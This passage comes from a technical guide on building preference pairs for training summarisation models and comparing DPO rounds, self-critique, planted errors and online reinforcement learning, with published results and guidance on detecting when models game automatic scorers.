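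Choi and colleagues also swapped the labels, training GPT-J to prefer its temperature-5 text to its beam-search summaries. AlignScore fell only from 89.2 to 87.6, while the correct labels had raised it to 91.6. The near-random text probably starts with such a low probability that training can multiply it many times over and still leave it an unlikely output. Pairs of similar summaries did far more damage. When greedy summaries were the rejected ones, AlignScore fell to 52.0 and ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9. In the published example, the model's output is blank.

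The rule can also teach a model to copy. The team ran three rounds, taking the chosen summaries from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original SFT model at temperatures of 5, 3 and 1. Over the three rounds, the summaries copied more and more sentences from the posts. By the third, one summary began with the post's title, almost word for word. Faithfulness scores also rose, because copied sentences are usually faithful, so a team that tracked only those scores would miss the problem.

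Two later retests were less favourable. Ye and colleagues applied the rule to four models on two datasets, and AlignScore fell in four of the eight cases, by up to 6.3 points. The test was harsh because it used the similar pairs that Choi and colleagues had already found unsuitable. The result also depends on the metric, since scores from FactCC, an older classifier trained to detect inserted factual errors, rose after training in all eight cases.

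In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without first fine-tuning it on reference summaries. Faithfulness, measured with MiniCheck, fell from 0.701 to 0.694 on BBC news and from 0.715 to 0.712 on CNN/Daily Mail, but rose from 0.437 to 0.456 on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations. Choosing labels by decoding method seems to achieve very little for a model that already summarises well.

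### Critique and repair

Hu and colleagues' own method, SCRPO, has the model find and correct errors in its summaries. The same Qwen model does every step:

1. Write a one-sentence summary of a document.
2. List the atomic facts in the summary.
3. Decide for each fact whether the document entails it, contradicts it or does neither. The hallucination score is the share of facts that the document does not entail.
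4. If the score is above zero, rewrite the summary to correct the unsupported facts, with as few changes as possible.
5. Repeat these steps several times for the same document.
6. Mark as chosen the rewritten version of the flawed summary with the lowest hallucination score. Mark as rejected the original summary with the highest score.

Suppose one summary has four facts, one of them unsupported, and another has five, three of them unsupported. Their scores, the fraction of facts that are unsupported, are 0.25 and 0.6. The corrected version of the first summary becomes the chosen one, and the uncorrected second summary becomes the rejected one.

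The procedure discards any summary in which the model finds no errors, so the chosen summary is always a rewrite. The model does not check the rewrite, which can contain new mistakes. In one example, an article on New Zealand's 2005 election gave Labour 50 seats and National 49 in a parliament of 122. The model's first summary wrongly put Labour one seat short of a majority. The rewrite removed that claim but called the result a tie, while still giving the seat counts as 50 and 49.

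The team made pairs from 10,000 training documents per dataset, without reference summaries. They trained with DPO plus a term that keeps the chosen summaries probable, and compared the full method with simpler uses of the same critiques. The table shows MiniCheck scores.

| Method | BBC news | CNN/Daily Mail | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Critique and repair of each test summary, no training | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
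| SFT on the repaired summaries | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| DPO on summaries ranked by critique alone | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| DPO with critique and repair | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

Ranking by critique alone is ordinary reranking with the model as its own scorer. It produced about 60% of the full method's gain on BBC news and on the conversations, and about 40% on CNN/Daily Mail. The repair step accounts for the rest. Reranking with a stronger outside scorer might have matched the full method, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

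Training also worked better than repairing each summary at the time of use, even though repair takes more compute per summary. The team thinks this is because training combines the model's knowledge of faithfulness across thousands of documents, whereas a repair draws on only one. The trained model's summary of the election article gave both seat counts correctly and mentioned neither a tie nor a near-majority.

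Checking every fact takes up to 63 model calls for nine summaries with four facts each: nine to write the summaries, nine to list their facts, 36 to check the facts and up to nine to make corrections. Reranking nine candidates with two scoring prompts, as Ri and colleagues did, takes 27. A version of SCRPO that needs fewer calls replaces the facts with one yes-or-no question about whether the summary contains hallucinated information, and uses the probabilities of the two answers as the score. It reached 0.748 on BBC news and 0.803 on CNN/Daily Mail, so a team could skip most of the checking with little loss of faithfulness.

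### More faithful summaries that leave more out

The rule for choosing pairs made a larger difference than the type of critique. Besides the extreme selection described above, the team tried pairing a random flawed original with a random rewrite. They also tried writing a single beam-search summary and pairing it with its own correction, which takes about seven calls per document if the summary has four facts. An LLM judge rated coherence and relevance out of five. These are the results on BBC news:

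| Selection rule | MiniCheck | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.701 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Random original and random rewrite | 0.748 | 4.04 | 4.17 |
| Extreme selection | 0.761 | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| One beam-search summary and its correction | 0.828 | 3.93 | 3.97 |

Pairing each summary with its correction takes the least computation and gave by far the most faithful model, but its summaries were less coherent and less relevant than the starting model's. On CNN/Daily Mail, this rule raised MiniCheck to 0.876, versus 0.806 for extreme selection, while coherence fell from 4.04 to 3.78. This is probably because a summary and its correction differ mainly in the corrected part. If the model often corrects a claim by deleting it, training teaches the model to leave things out. Hu and colleagues chose extreme selection as the better balance. A team that cares mostly about faithfulness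 might prefer the correction pairs, provided it also measures coverage.

Six raters compared summaries that a model wrote of 80 BBC articles before and after training with extreme selection. On faithfulness, the trained model won 24% of comparisons, tied 75% and lost 1%. Raters had to record a tie whenever both summaries contained an error, even if one contained many more, so the ties hide some differences. General quality hardly changed, with the trained model winning 31% of comparisons and losing 28%.

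The training carried over well to similar documents. A model trained on CNN/Daily Mail articles scored 0.793 on BBC news, compared with 0.761 for a model trained on BBC articles. Training on BBC news helped less with chat conversations, raising the score by 0.034, compared with 0.086 for training on conversations.

### How large the model must be

A model can only learn from its own critiques if they are mostly right. Hu and colleagues ran SCRPO on BBC news with four sizes of Qwen2.5. The 3B and 7B models improved, but the 0.5B and 1.5B models became much less faithful. For this model family and task, the minimum size for SCRPO to help is therefore between 1.5B and 3B parameters. It may be higher for longer summaries or more technical documents.

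An outside error detector can help where self-critique fails. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 29 when prompted normally and 31 when it revised its summaries without a detector. The count fell to 25 when it revised them using findings from MedCat, a program that links medical terms in the note and the summary to standard vocabularies. It fell to 22 when the detector was a language model prompted with a list of clinical error types.

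The team then marked the revised summaries as chosen and the originals as rejected, and trained the model with DPO. The best version, which used MedCat, produced 15 hallucinations with no revision at the time of use. Unsupported medical conditions fell from eight to three, but statements that contradicted the notes stayed at eight. The same training cut the hallucination count from 26 to 13 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and from 15 to 13 for a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, although only one clinician checked the results for these two models. Seethakantha and colleagues tested nothing smaller, so it is unknown whether a detector would help the models that SCRPO made worse.

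### Planting errors in good summaries

Instead of finding errors, a program can insert them. The label is then known from the start, and no scorer has to judge the summaries. Lakara and colleagues start from a reference summary, which serves as the chosen one, and build the rejected one in three steps:

1. Find the named entities in the reference summary, such as people, places and dates, with a standard language-processing tool.
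2. Ask a language model for a close but different value for each, and substitute it.
3. Have a language model paraphrase one or more sentences, with an invitation to enrich them with relevant details. Since this model works from the sentence alone, the details it adds have no basis in the source.

Training with false entities alone gave a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly below SFT. This score is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judged to be supported by the source. The model improved only when one sentence was paraphrased as well.

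The benefit disappeared in larger models:

| Parameters | Before training | SFT on references | DPO with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Even the gains for the small models are uncertain. A fuller version of the results reports a score of 0.75 for the smallest model after SFT, which would halve its gain from DPO, and a standard deviation of 0.04 for its DPO score. Still, planted errors did not harm the two Qwen sizes that self-critique made worse.

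Lakara and colleagues found that training with three rejected summaries per document never beat training with one. They tried averaging the three log-ratios in the DPO loss, comparing the chosen summary with all three at once and, for the smallest model, treating them as separate pairs. They conclude that less is more, but the extra rejected summaries were also more heavily paraphrased, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using more of them. Three lightly altered summaries might have done better.

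In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) get the model to produce the errors itself. They fine-tune a model on half of the reference summaries, then generate a flawed summary for each document in the other half. At each step, they randomly choose whether to take the next token from the fine-tuned model, which sees the document, or from the original model, which sees only the summary so far. After "the patient was given", for example, the fine-tuned model might name the drug in the record, while the original model would name any common drug. In each preference pair, the reference summary is the chosen one and the flawed summary is the rejected one.

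The share of tokens from the original model controls how obvious the errors are. With a low share, the two summaries are too alike, and training lowers the probability of both until the model starts to repeat itself. With a high share, the model can tell the summaries apart so easily that it learns almost nothing beyond SFT. Shares between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found a similar pattern in code completion, where planted errors that only some LLM judges detected gave the largest gain per example.

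With Llama-2-7B, SCOPE raised AlignScore from SFT's 80.7 to 83.7 on chat conversations, from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC news and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical articles. GPT-4 rated SCOPE's summaries of medical articles more faithful than the SFT model's in 74.5% of comparisons and less faithful in under 3%. Human raters compared only descriptions of tables, and rated SCOPE's more faithful 40% of the time and less faithful 15% of the time.

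These gains may depend on a weak starting point. When Hu and colleagues applied SCOPE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the fine-tuning on references, the MiniCheck score rose by at most 0.012 on any of their three datasets. SFT on BBC references teaches a model to add unsupported facts, which leaves more for SCOPE to correct. SCOPE's score of 65.1 on BBC news is still far below the 86.1 that Ye and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model, without fine-tuning on that dataset.

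Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model makes on its own. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that, in models that describe images, the most common hallucinations remained the most common after DPO on errors from other sources. Likewise, if a summariser tends to confuse who said what, training it on false dates will do little to fix that. SCOPE reduces the mismatch by using the model's own tendencies, but the forced mixture still isn't what the model would write by itself.

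### When to use these methods instead of reranking

All of these methods aim to improve faithfulness, so reranking is normally the better choice for a team that wants better coverage. SCRPO's corrections address only unsupported facts and cannot add a missing key point. A team could create rejected summaries by deleting key points from good ones, but none of these studies tested this.

The decoding rule is worth considering only when no usable scorer exists, for example in a language without good entailment models, and the model's random samples are clearly worse than its beam-search output. Reading 50 pairs by hand would show whether the samples are clearly worse. Even weak metrics, where available, make better labels than the decoding rule, as Ye and colleagues found with BART.

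Critique and repair is the better choice when most candidates for a document contain an unsupported claim, because a repair can produce a better summary than any in the pool, while reranking can only choose the least bad one. The model needs roughly three billion parameters or more, and in a specialised field it should have an outside detector. A team that already has a good scorer can also use it to check the corrected summaries, which SCRPO does not do.

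Planted errors suit small models and cases where the team knows which mistakes matter most, such as wrong doses or dates. They also require accurate chosen summaries, and reference summaries are often inaccurate. In the clinical study, SFT on summaries written by clinicians raised the number of hallucinations from 29 to 57, so a team that plans to use references as chosen summaries should first check them against their sources.

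## Training on the pairs and repeating the loop

After building the preference pairs, a team must still decide how heavily to train on them and whether to use the trained model to generate candidates for another round.

### How far one round moves the model

Published summarisation runs use a $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues chose 0.5 for TL;DR, as did Amini and colleagues for GPT-J. Ri and colleagues chose 0.1 for political summaries. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, chose 0.03 for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the Reddit comparisons.

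Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula that shows how much this range matters. If a share $\gamma$ of judgements favour the chosen summary, ideal DPO training takes the reference model's odds of the chosen summary over the rejected one and multiplies them by

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When 90% of judgements agree, this multiplier is 81 with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and about 3.5 billion with a $\beta$ of 0.1. A metric always ranks a given pair the same way, so $\gamma$ is 1 in the training data and the ideal odds are infinite. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the odds.

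In practice, the number of training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step) matter as much as $\beta$. When Amini and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, its KL divergence from the starting model rose about tenfold after they increased the number of pairs from 7,500 to 10,000.

Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate in Ri and colleagues' experiment. The rate depends partly on whether training changes the whole model or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), usually needs a higher rate than full training. For chat models, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used 0.000005 with a fairly large LoRA adapter, while *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a tenth of that rate.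 A team could start with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a rate of 0.000001 for full training or 0.000005 for an adapter, then try rates three times higher and lower.

Adapters also save memory, because switching the adapter off gives the reference model without loading a second copy. The reference is usually the model that starts the round. With full training, a team can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts, because they don't change during the round.

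One or two passes over the pairs are normally enough. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain after the first pass. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept training two chat models on a fixed set of pairs. A second stage lowered one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.4% to 5.0% and raised the other's from 20.2% to 21.0%.

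### When the chosen summary becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked example near the start, the chosen summary had a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 have the same difference and give the same loss, but a log-ratio of −4 means the chosen summary is about 55 times less probable than under the reference model.

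This can happen although the loss rewards a higher probability for the chosen summary, because the same weights produce both summaries. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients, the directions in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected summary fastest. A small training step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, and the chosen summary's log-probability changes in proportion to

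$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = |g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected summary's gradient is sufficiently larger. Two summaries of one document share names and phrases, so their gradients often overlap. The rejected summary tends to have the larger gradient when it contains less probable words.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this fall in a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on school maths problems. The chosen texts were solutions with the right answer, and their probability dropped during plain DPO. The remedy was to add a likelihood term to the loss:

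$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen text in tokens, and the team set $\alpha$ to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2. The probability of the chosen solutions then rose during training. Accuracy reached 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. SFT on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2% and raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

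The added likelihood term matters most late in training. For a chosen summary of 60 tokens, it pushes the log-probability up with a strength of 1/60, or 0.017. In the worked example, where $\beta$ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, DPO's push is 0.038. Once the margin reaches 3, DPO's push falls to 0.005, and the likelihood term becomes the main force keeping the chosen summary probable. The likelihood term is ten times weaker for a 600-token summary, so long summaries may need a larger $\alpha$.

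The benefit may be smaller outside maths. Shen and colleagues found that adding the likelihood term to plain DPO made only a marginal difference to chat scores, and their own variant of DPO improved the model even while the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. A correct solution to a hard problem can be rare, so making it more likely is valuable in itself, whereas a good summary usually has many equally good alternatives, so losing some probability on one of them need not hurt. A summarisation team should record the average log-probability of the chosen summaries during training. If it drops steeply and the output gets worse, adding the likelihood term is an easy correction.

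### Offsets and ties

Amini and colleagues' answer to DPO's equal treatment of slight and strong preferences is an offset, $\Delta$, which grows with the score gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha \log(s_w - s_l)$$

The scores of the two summaries are $s_w$ and $s_l$, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. A one-point gap gives an offset of zero, which is plain DPO, and a three-point gap gives an offset of 1.1. To reach the same loss as plain DPO with the 1.1 offset, the difference between the log-ratios must be 2.2 larger if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 11 larger if $\beta$ is 0.1. A team that changes $\beta$ should therefore also retune $\alpha$.

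On TL;DR, the scores were human ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the offset version's summaries of 100 posts with plain DPO's at five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the results are weak evidence of a small gain. Offsets helped more when there were few pairs. In a test on reducing toxic text, plain DPO had almost no effect with 8,000 or 9,000 prompts, while the offset version cut toxicity nearly in half. With 10,000 prompts, plain DPO came closer to the offset version.

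Automatic scores need rescaling before they are used to set offsets. AlignScore runs from 0 to 1, so the gap between two summaries is at most 1 and the offset is never positive. A gap of 0.2 gives an offset of −1.6, which makes the loss less demanding than plain DPO. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation avoids this. Offsets, like a minimum score gap, also magnify any bias in the scorer, such as a preference for long summaries. Loss functions that correct for wrong labels address a separate problem.

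Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the opposite case, ties, on TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For each post, they treated the pair that an earlier DPO model separated least as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data. Adding them to plain DPO lowered the win rate against human-written summaries and kept the trained model closer to the reference model. The formula with $\gamma$ explains the second effect. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the ideal model keeps the reference model's odds between the two summaries.

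The team then replaced Bradley–Terry with models that allow ties. In one of them, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the probabilities with the team's settings are

$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \log 3), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = 8\,\sigma(d - \log 3)\,\sigma(-d - \log 3)$$

where $d$ is the DPO margin, $\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$. Two equal summaries have a 50% chance of a tie. Clear pairs in effect get a fixed offset of $\log 3$, about 1.1, and tied pairs pull the margin towards zero. With this loss, adding ties no longer lowered the win rate, and the model still stayed closer to the reference.

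Discarding ties is the simpler default. A tie-aware loss is worth trying if training moves the model too far, but only after the team has made the scores more fine-grained, because two summaries with the same mark on a five-point scale often differ in quality.

### The algorithm for several rounds

Call the starting summariser $M_0$ and the model after $t$ rounds $M_t$. Each round has four steps:

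1. Build preference pairs from $M_t$'s own summaries of a set of training documents.
2. Add pairs from earlier rounds or other sources, if the team keeps any.
3. Make two copies of $M_t$. Freeze one as the reference model and train the other on the pairs. The trained copy is $M_{t+1}$.
4. Compare $M_{t+1}$ with $M_t$ on held-out documents, then continue, stop or go back to $M_t$.

Each round can reuse the same documents or use new ones. Pang and colleagues used the same set of about 7,500 maths problems each time, and suggest that this limits how much the model can gain. Shen and colleagues had the chat model write new instructions for each round. Summarisation teams seldom lack documents, so they can split a collection into a separate part for each round. Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per round. With the total number of pairs fixed, using more, smaller rounds gave higher scores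 and steadier training, but going below 20,000 pairs per round brought little further improvement.

Whether to keep old pairs depends on who labelled them. Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed pairs from an existing dataset with new pairs that the model had written and scored itself, and got their best result with half of each, though in the first round the mixture scored 19.0% and new pairs alone scored 18.9%. GPT-4 had labelled the old pairs, and its labels were probably better than the model's own. Pairs left over from a previous round have no such advantage, since they come from an older model and the same scorer. A team can normally discard those and keep any human-labelled ones.

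The choice of reference model determines how far repetition can go. If the reference stays at $M_0$, the ideal result of every round is the same, $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its sum, and later rounds only bring the model closer to it. If each round uses its own starting model as the reference, the ideal changes multiply. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

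If the reference is reset each round, $T$ ideal rounds at $\beta$ produce the same result as one ideal round at $\beta/T$, so three rounds at 0.1 allow as much drift as one at 0.033. The chat and maths experiments here all reset the reference, which lets the model keep improving but also lets the scorer's errors accumulate. A team that resets it should raise $\beta$ in later rounds if the summaries begin to get worse.

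The scorer can also be retrained between rounds. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) retrained their maths scorer after each round, using a larger model's labels for the latest solutions. Each new scorer was 0.3 to 0.5 points better than the previous one at picking the best of 64 solutions, a modest gain for relabelling thousands of texts. Average scores from different rounds also can't be compared when the scorer changes, so a team that retrains its scorer needs a separate, fixed metric to track progress.

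### Fresh pairs against fixed pairs

On-policy pairs are sampled from the current model, so they contain mistakes it still makes. Fixed pairs go out of date because once the model has stopped writing one kind of bad summary, making that kind even less likely changes nothing.

In a single round of chat training, Shen and colleagues replaced other models' answers with the trained model's own, keeping the prompts and the ranking model the same. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. About two thirds of the raw gain was therefore associated with longer answers.

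Repeating the round usually improves results further, but by less each time. None of the results in the table are for summaries. The maths row shows accuracy and the others show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in per cent.

| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, maths | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 | – |
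| Chen, Liu and colleagues, chat | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues, chat | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 | – | – |

The second round produced a large gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment because it was the first to use on-policy pairs. Their first round used answers from an existing dataset. In the last two rows, training started from models that had already had one round of DPO on fixed pairs.

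More rounds also mean more data, so Pang and colleagues tested whether the extra data explains the gain. One round on twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. Roughly a third of the second round's improvement could therefore come from having more pairs, and the rest from generating them with a better model.

Results for summaries are less encouraging. BRIO's second round added only 0.23 ROUGE-1 points. Over Choi and colleagues' three rounds, summaries became more faithful but also copied more text. Two rounds are a reasonable plan for a summariser, with a third only if the second clearly helped.

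### Growing length

If a scorer slightly overrates long texts, each later round starts from a model that already writes longer ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third round without a length penalty, while GPT-4's averaged about 2,000. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the length-adjusted rate was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the repeatedly trained model scored 18.1%, while a model trained with one round of DPO scored 22.1%.

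Their remedy adds the length difference between the two texts to the DPO margin:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the value used in the experiments, a chosen summary that is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.6 to the margin. At the start of training, that pair gets a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5. If the chosen summary is 30 tokens shorter, the pair gets a weight of 0.65, so the model learns nearly twice as much from it. Over three rounds, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters and the length-adjusted win rate rose to 50.5%. The Arena-Hard score improved only to 20.7%, still below the single-round score.

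Chen, Liu and colleagues correct for length in the scores instead of the loss. They subtract $\alpha$ times an answer's length from its score before selecting pairs, and choose the $\alpha$ at which the chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. Chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones without the correction and 21 characters shorter with it. After one round of training on new pairs alone, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.9% with the correction, compared with 13.3% without it. Doubling $\alpha$ cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

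This second method suits summarisation well because a team can set $\alpha$ from the scored candidates without a training run. The team should recalculate $\alpha$ in each round, as the typical length of the model's summaries changes.

Shen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the similarity of self-generated pairs. They add an offset that depends on how much more probable the chosen text is than the rejected one under the reference model. Longer texts are less probable, so the offset gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter text won. The offset and the likelihood term together gave better chat results than plain DPO at the same length. They also found that length was generally less of a problem with stronger starting models.

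### Narrowing differences and stagnation

Candidates from one model resemble each other. Shen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.86 between the chosen and rejected answers when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 when other models wrote them, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They did not track this over rounds, but training towards high scores should narrow the range of candidates further. If one round taught a model to write as though each output were the highest-scoring of nine earlier candidates, and its scores had been normally distributed, their standard deviation would fall by about 40%.

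When summaries become closer in quality, the scorer ranks them less accurately because its errors stay the same size. For example, if a scorer's correlation with true quality is 0.65 and the spread of true quality falls by 40%, the correlation drops to 0.46. The share of random pairs it puts in the right order then falls from 73% to 65%. A scorer that passed its test before the first round may fail by the third, so a team should repeat the test on 100 or 200 pairs from the current model.

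Raising the temperature restores some variety. Pang and colleagues sampled at 0.8 in the first two rounds and at 1.3 in the next two, hoping to get enough wrong solutions for the rejected side. Tu and colleagues found that progress had nearly stopped after three rounds at 0.7. They used 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the sixth, and reported further gains. A higher temperature also produces more unsupported claims in summaries, so the minimum score for chosen summaries matters more.

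Higher temperatures delay stagnation but don't prevent it. The maths model gained only 0.5 points in its fourth round, and Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds. Other abilities can decline over repeated rounds. The maths accuracy of Liu and colleagues' chat model fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

### The model's own implied reward as the scorer

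After one round of DPO, $\beta h(y)$ can serve as a score, because DPO treats this scaled log-ratio as the reward. A team could rank new candidates by it without another scorer, using the model from before the round as the reference.

The evidence on the implied reward's accuracy conflicts. On 500 pairs of a chat model's own answers, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the implied reward agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of scorer about equally accurate on data like their training data, but the implied reward usually did worse on other data. Across five such settings, it was three percentage points less accurate on average, and seven points at worst. After training on Reddit summaries, for example, it was less accurate than the separate reward model on news summaries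 from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The two studies are compatible because Chen, Liu and colleagues built their pairs from prompts in the dataset that had trained the scorer, while Lin and colleagues changed the prompts or the source of the answers. In a repeated loop, the answers change every round, and often the documents do too. When Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of chat training on new prompts, the win rate reached 13.9% with a separate reward model and 11.1% with the implied one.

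There is little reason to switch to the implied reward if the loop began with a metric, because the implied reward is an imperfect copy of that metric and the original is still available. Switching makes more sense when the first round used human-labelled preferences and no good scorer exists for the task.

### When to stop

After each round, a team can run the old and new models on a few hundred held-out documents and apply four rules. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

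- Stop if a metric other than the scorer improves by less than two standard errors. With 400 documents and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the per-document change, this means a rise of less than 0.02.
- Go back to the previous model if the scorer's average rises while the other metric falls.
- Go back if summaries have grown by more than 10% without covering more of the source, or if the share of copied text has jumped.
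- If fewer than half the documents yield a pair under the original rules, raise the temperature once. Stop if that doesn't help.

It is better to keep every round's model and choose among them at the end than to assume that the last is the best.

### Online reinforcement learning as the alternative

Repeated DPO alternates between generating a large set of pairs and training on it. Online reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch of new summaries, so the training data is almost always on-policy. The common method is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is lighter than PPO because it doesn't need a second network to estimate expected rewards. For each document the model writes a group of summaries, and each gets an advantage:

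$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training raises the probability of summaries with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. Unlike DPO on one pair, this method can use every candidate in the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Scores of 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701 give the same advantages as scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, although the smaller differences may be pure noise. A DPO loop with a minimum score gap would discard a document whose summaries scored this closely. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores with their ranks. On chat data, it matched GRPO's final reward at an earlier training step, and its answers at that point won 52% of comparisons with those of the fully trained GRPO model. Ranks limit the influence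 of extreme scores, but they also turn tiny differences into definite preferences.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models to summarise conversations between several speakers. On Chinese customer-service dialogues, rewarding BERTScore alone lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 score from 51.1 after SFT to 48.4. Adding rewards for ROUGE and suitable length raised it to 59.1. Since the test used the same metrics as the reward, the gain mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

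The English results are more informative about quality. With only the three metric rewards, a separate detector found support for 69% of the claims in the summaries, compared with 75% for the human references. When the team added a language model's scores for coverage, inference, faithfulness and concision, the figure rose to 84%, while ROUGE-1 fell by one point. No people rated the summaries, and the "human preference" scores come from a reward model. The paper's comparison with GPT models is also unreliable, because it lists identical ROUGE scores for them on the Chinese and English datasets.

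Mei and colleagues show that the choice of reward matters as much in GRPO as the choice of scorer does in DPO. They did not train a DPO model for comparison, so their results are not evidence that online reinforcement learning is better than repeated DPO.

Tu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, in maths. After six rounds of DPO, their model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks. Two models that other teams trained from the same starting point with online reinforcement learning averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. The three are effectively level, because one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems and one more correct answer on it would raise the average by 0.7 points. The DPO model took less than a day to train on four GPUs, or three days on one. One of the other models took a day on 8 GPUs and the other took a day and a half on 32, although the types of GPU differed.

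Scoring can widen the difference for summaries. Mei and colleagues' settings of four summaries per dialogue and 100 passes require scoring 400 summaries for each dialogue, while three DPO rounds with nine candidates each require 27. The extra scoring matters little with ROUGE but a great deal with an LLM judge. Repeated DPO also lets a team read the pairs and retest the scorer before each round, whereas in online training the model can exploit a flaw in the scorer for thousands of updates before anyone checks.

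Repeated DPO is the better starting point for most summarisation teams. Online training is worth trying once more DPO rounds stop helping, provided the scorer is fast and still ranks the model's summaries reliably. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to fall behind in long, large-scale training because it explores too few new outputs.

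## Checking the trained model

Training on scored pairs almost always raises the scorer's average, so the rise is weak evidence that the summaries got better. Chen, Yang and colleagues found an extreme case in machine translation, where they sampled English translations of Chinese text, ranked them with the automatic metric BLEURT, and trained on the pairs with DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the BLEURT average rose from 61.6 to 67.7, higher than in any of their other runs on that language pair, so anyone selecting by BLEURT would have chosen this model. But COMET, a metric not used in training, fell from 77.9 to 70.2, and the translations had become repetitive and three times as long as the references. With $\beta$ at 0.2, BLEURT reached only 66.2, but COMET rose to 80.8 and the length was close to normal.

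### Four ways to game a summary scorer

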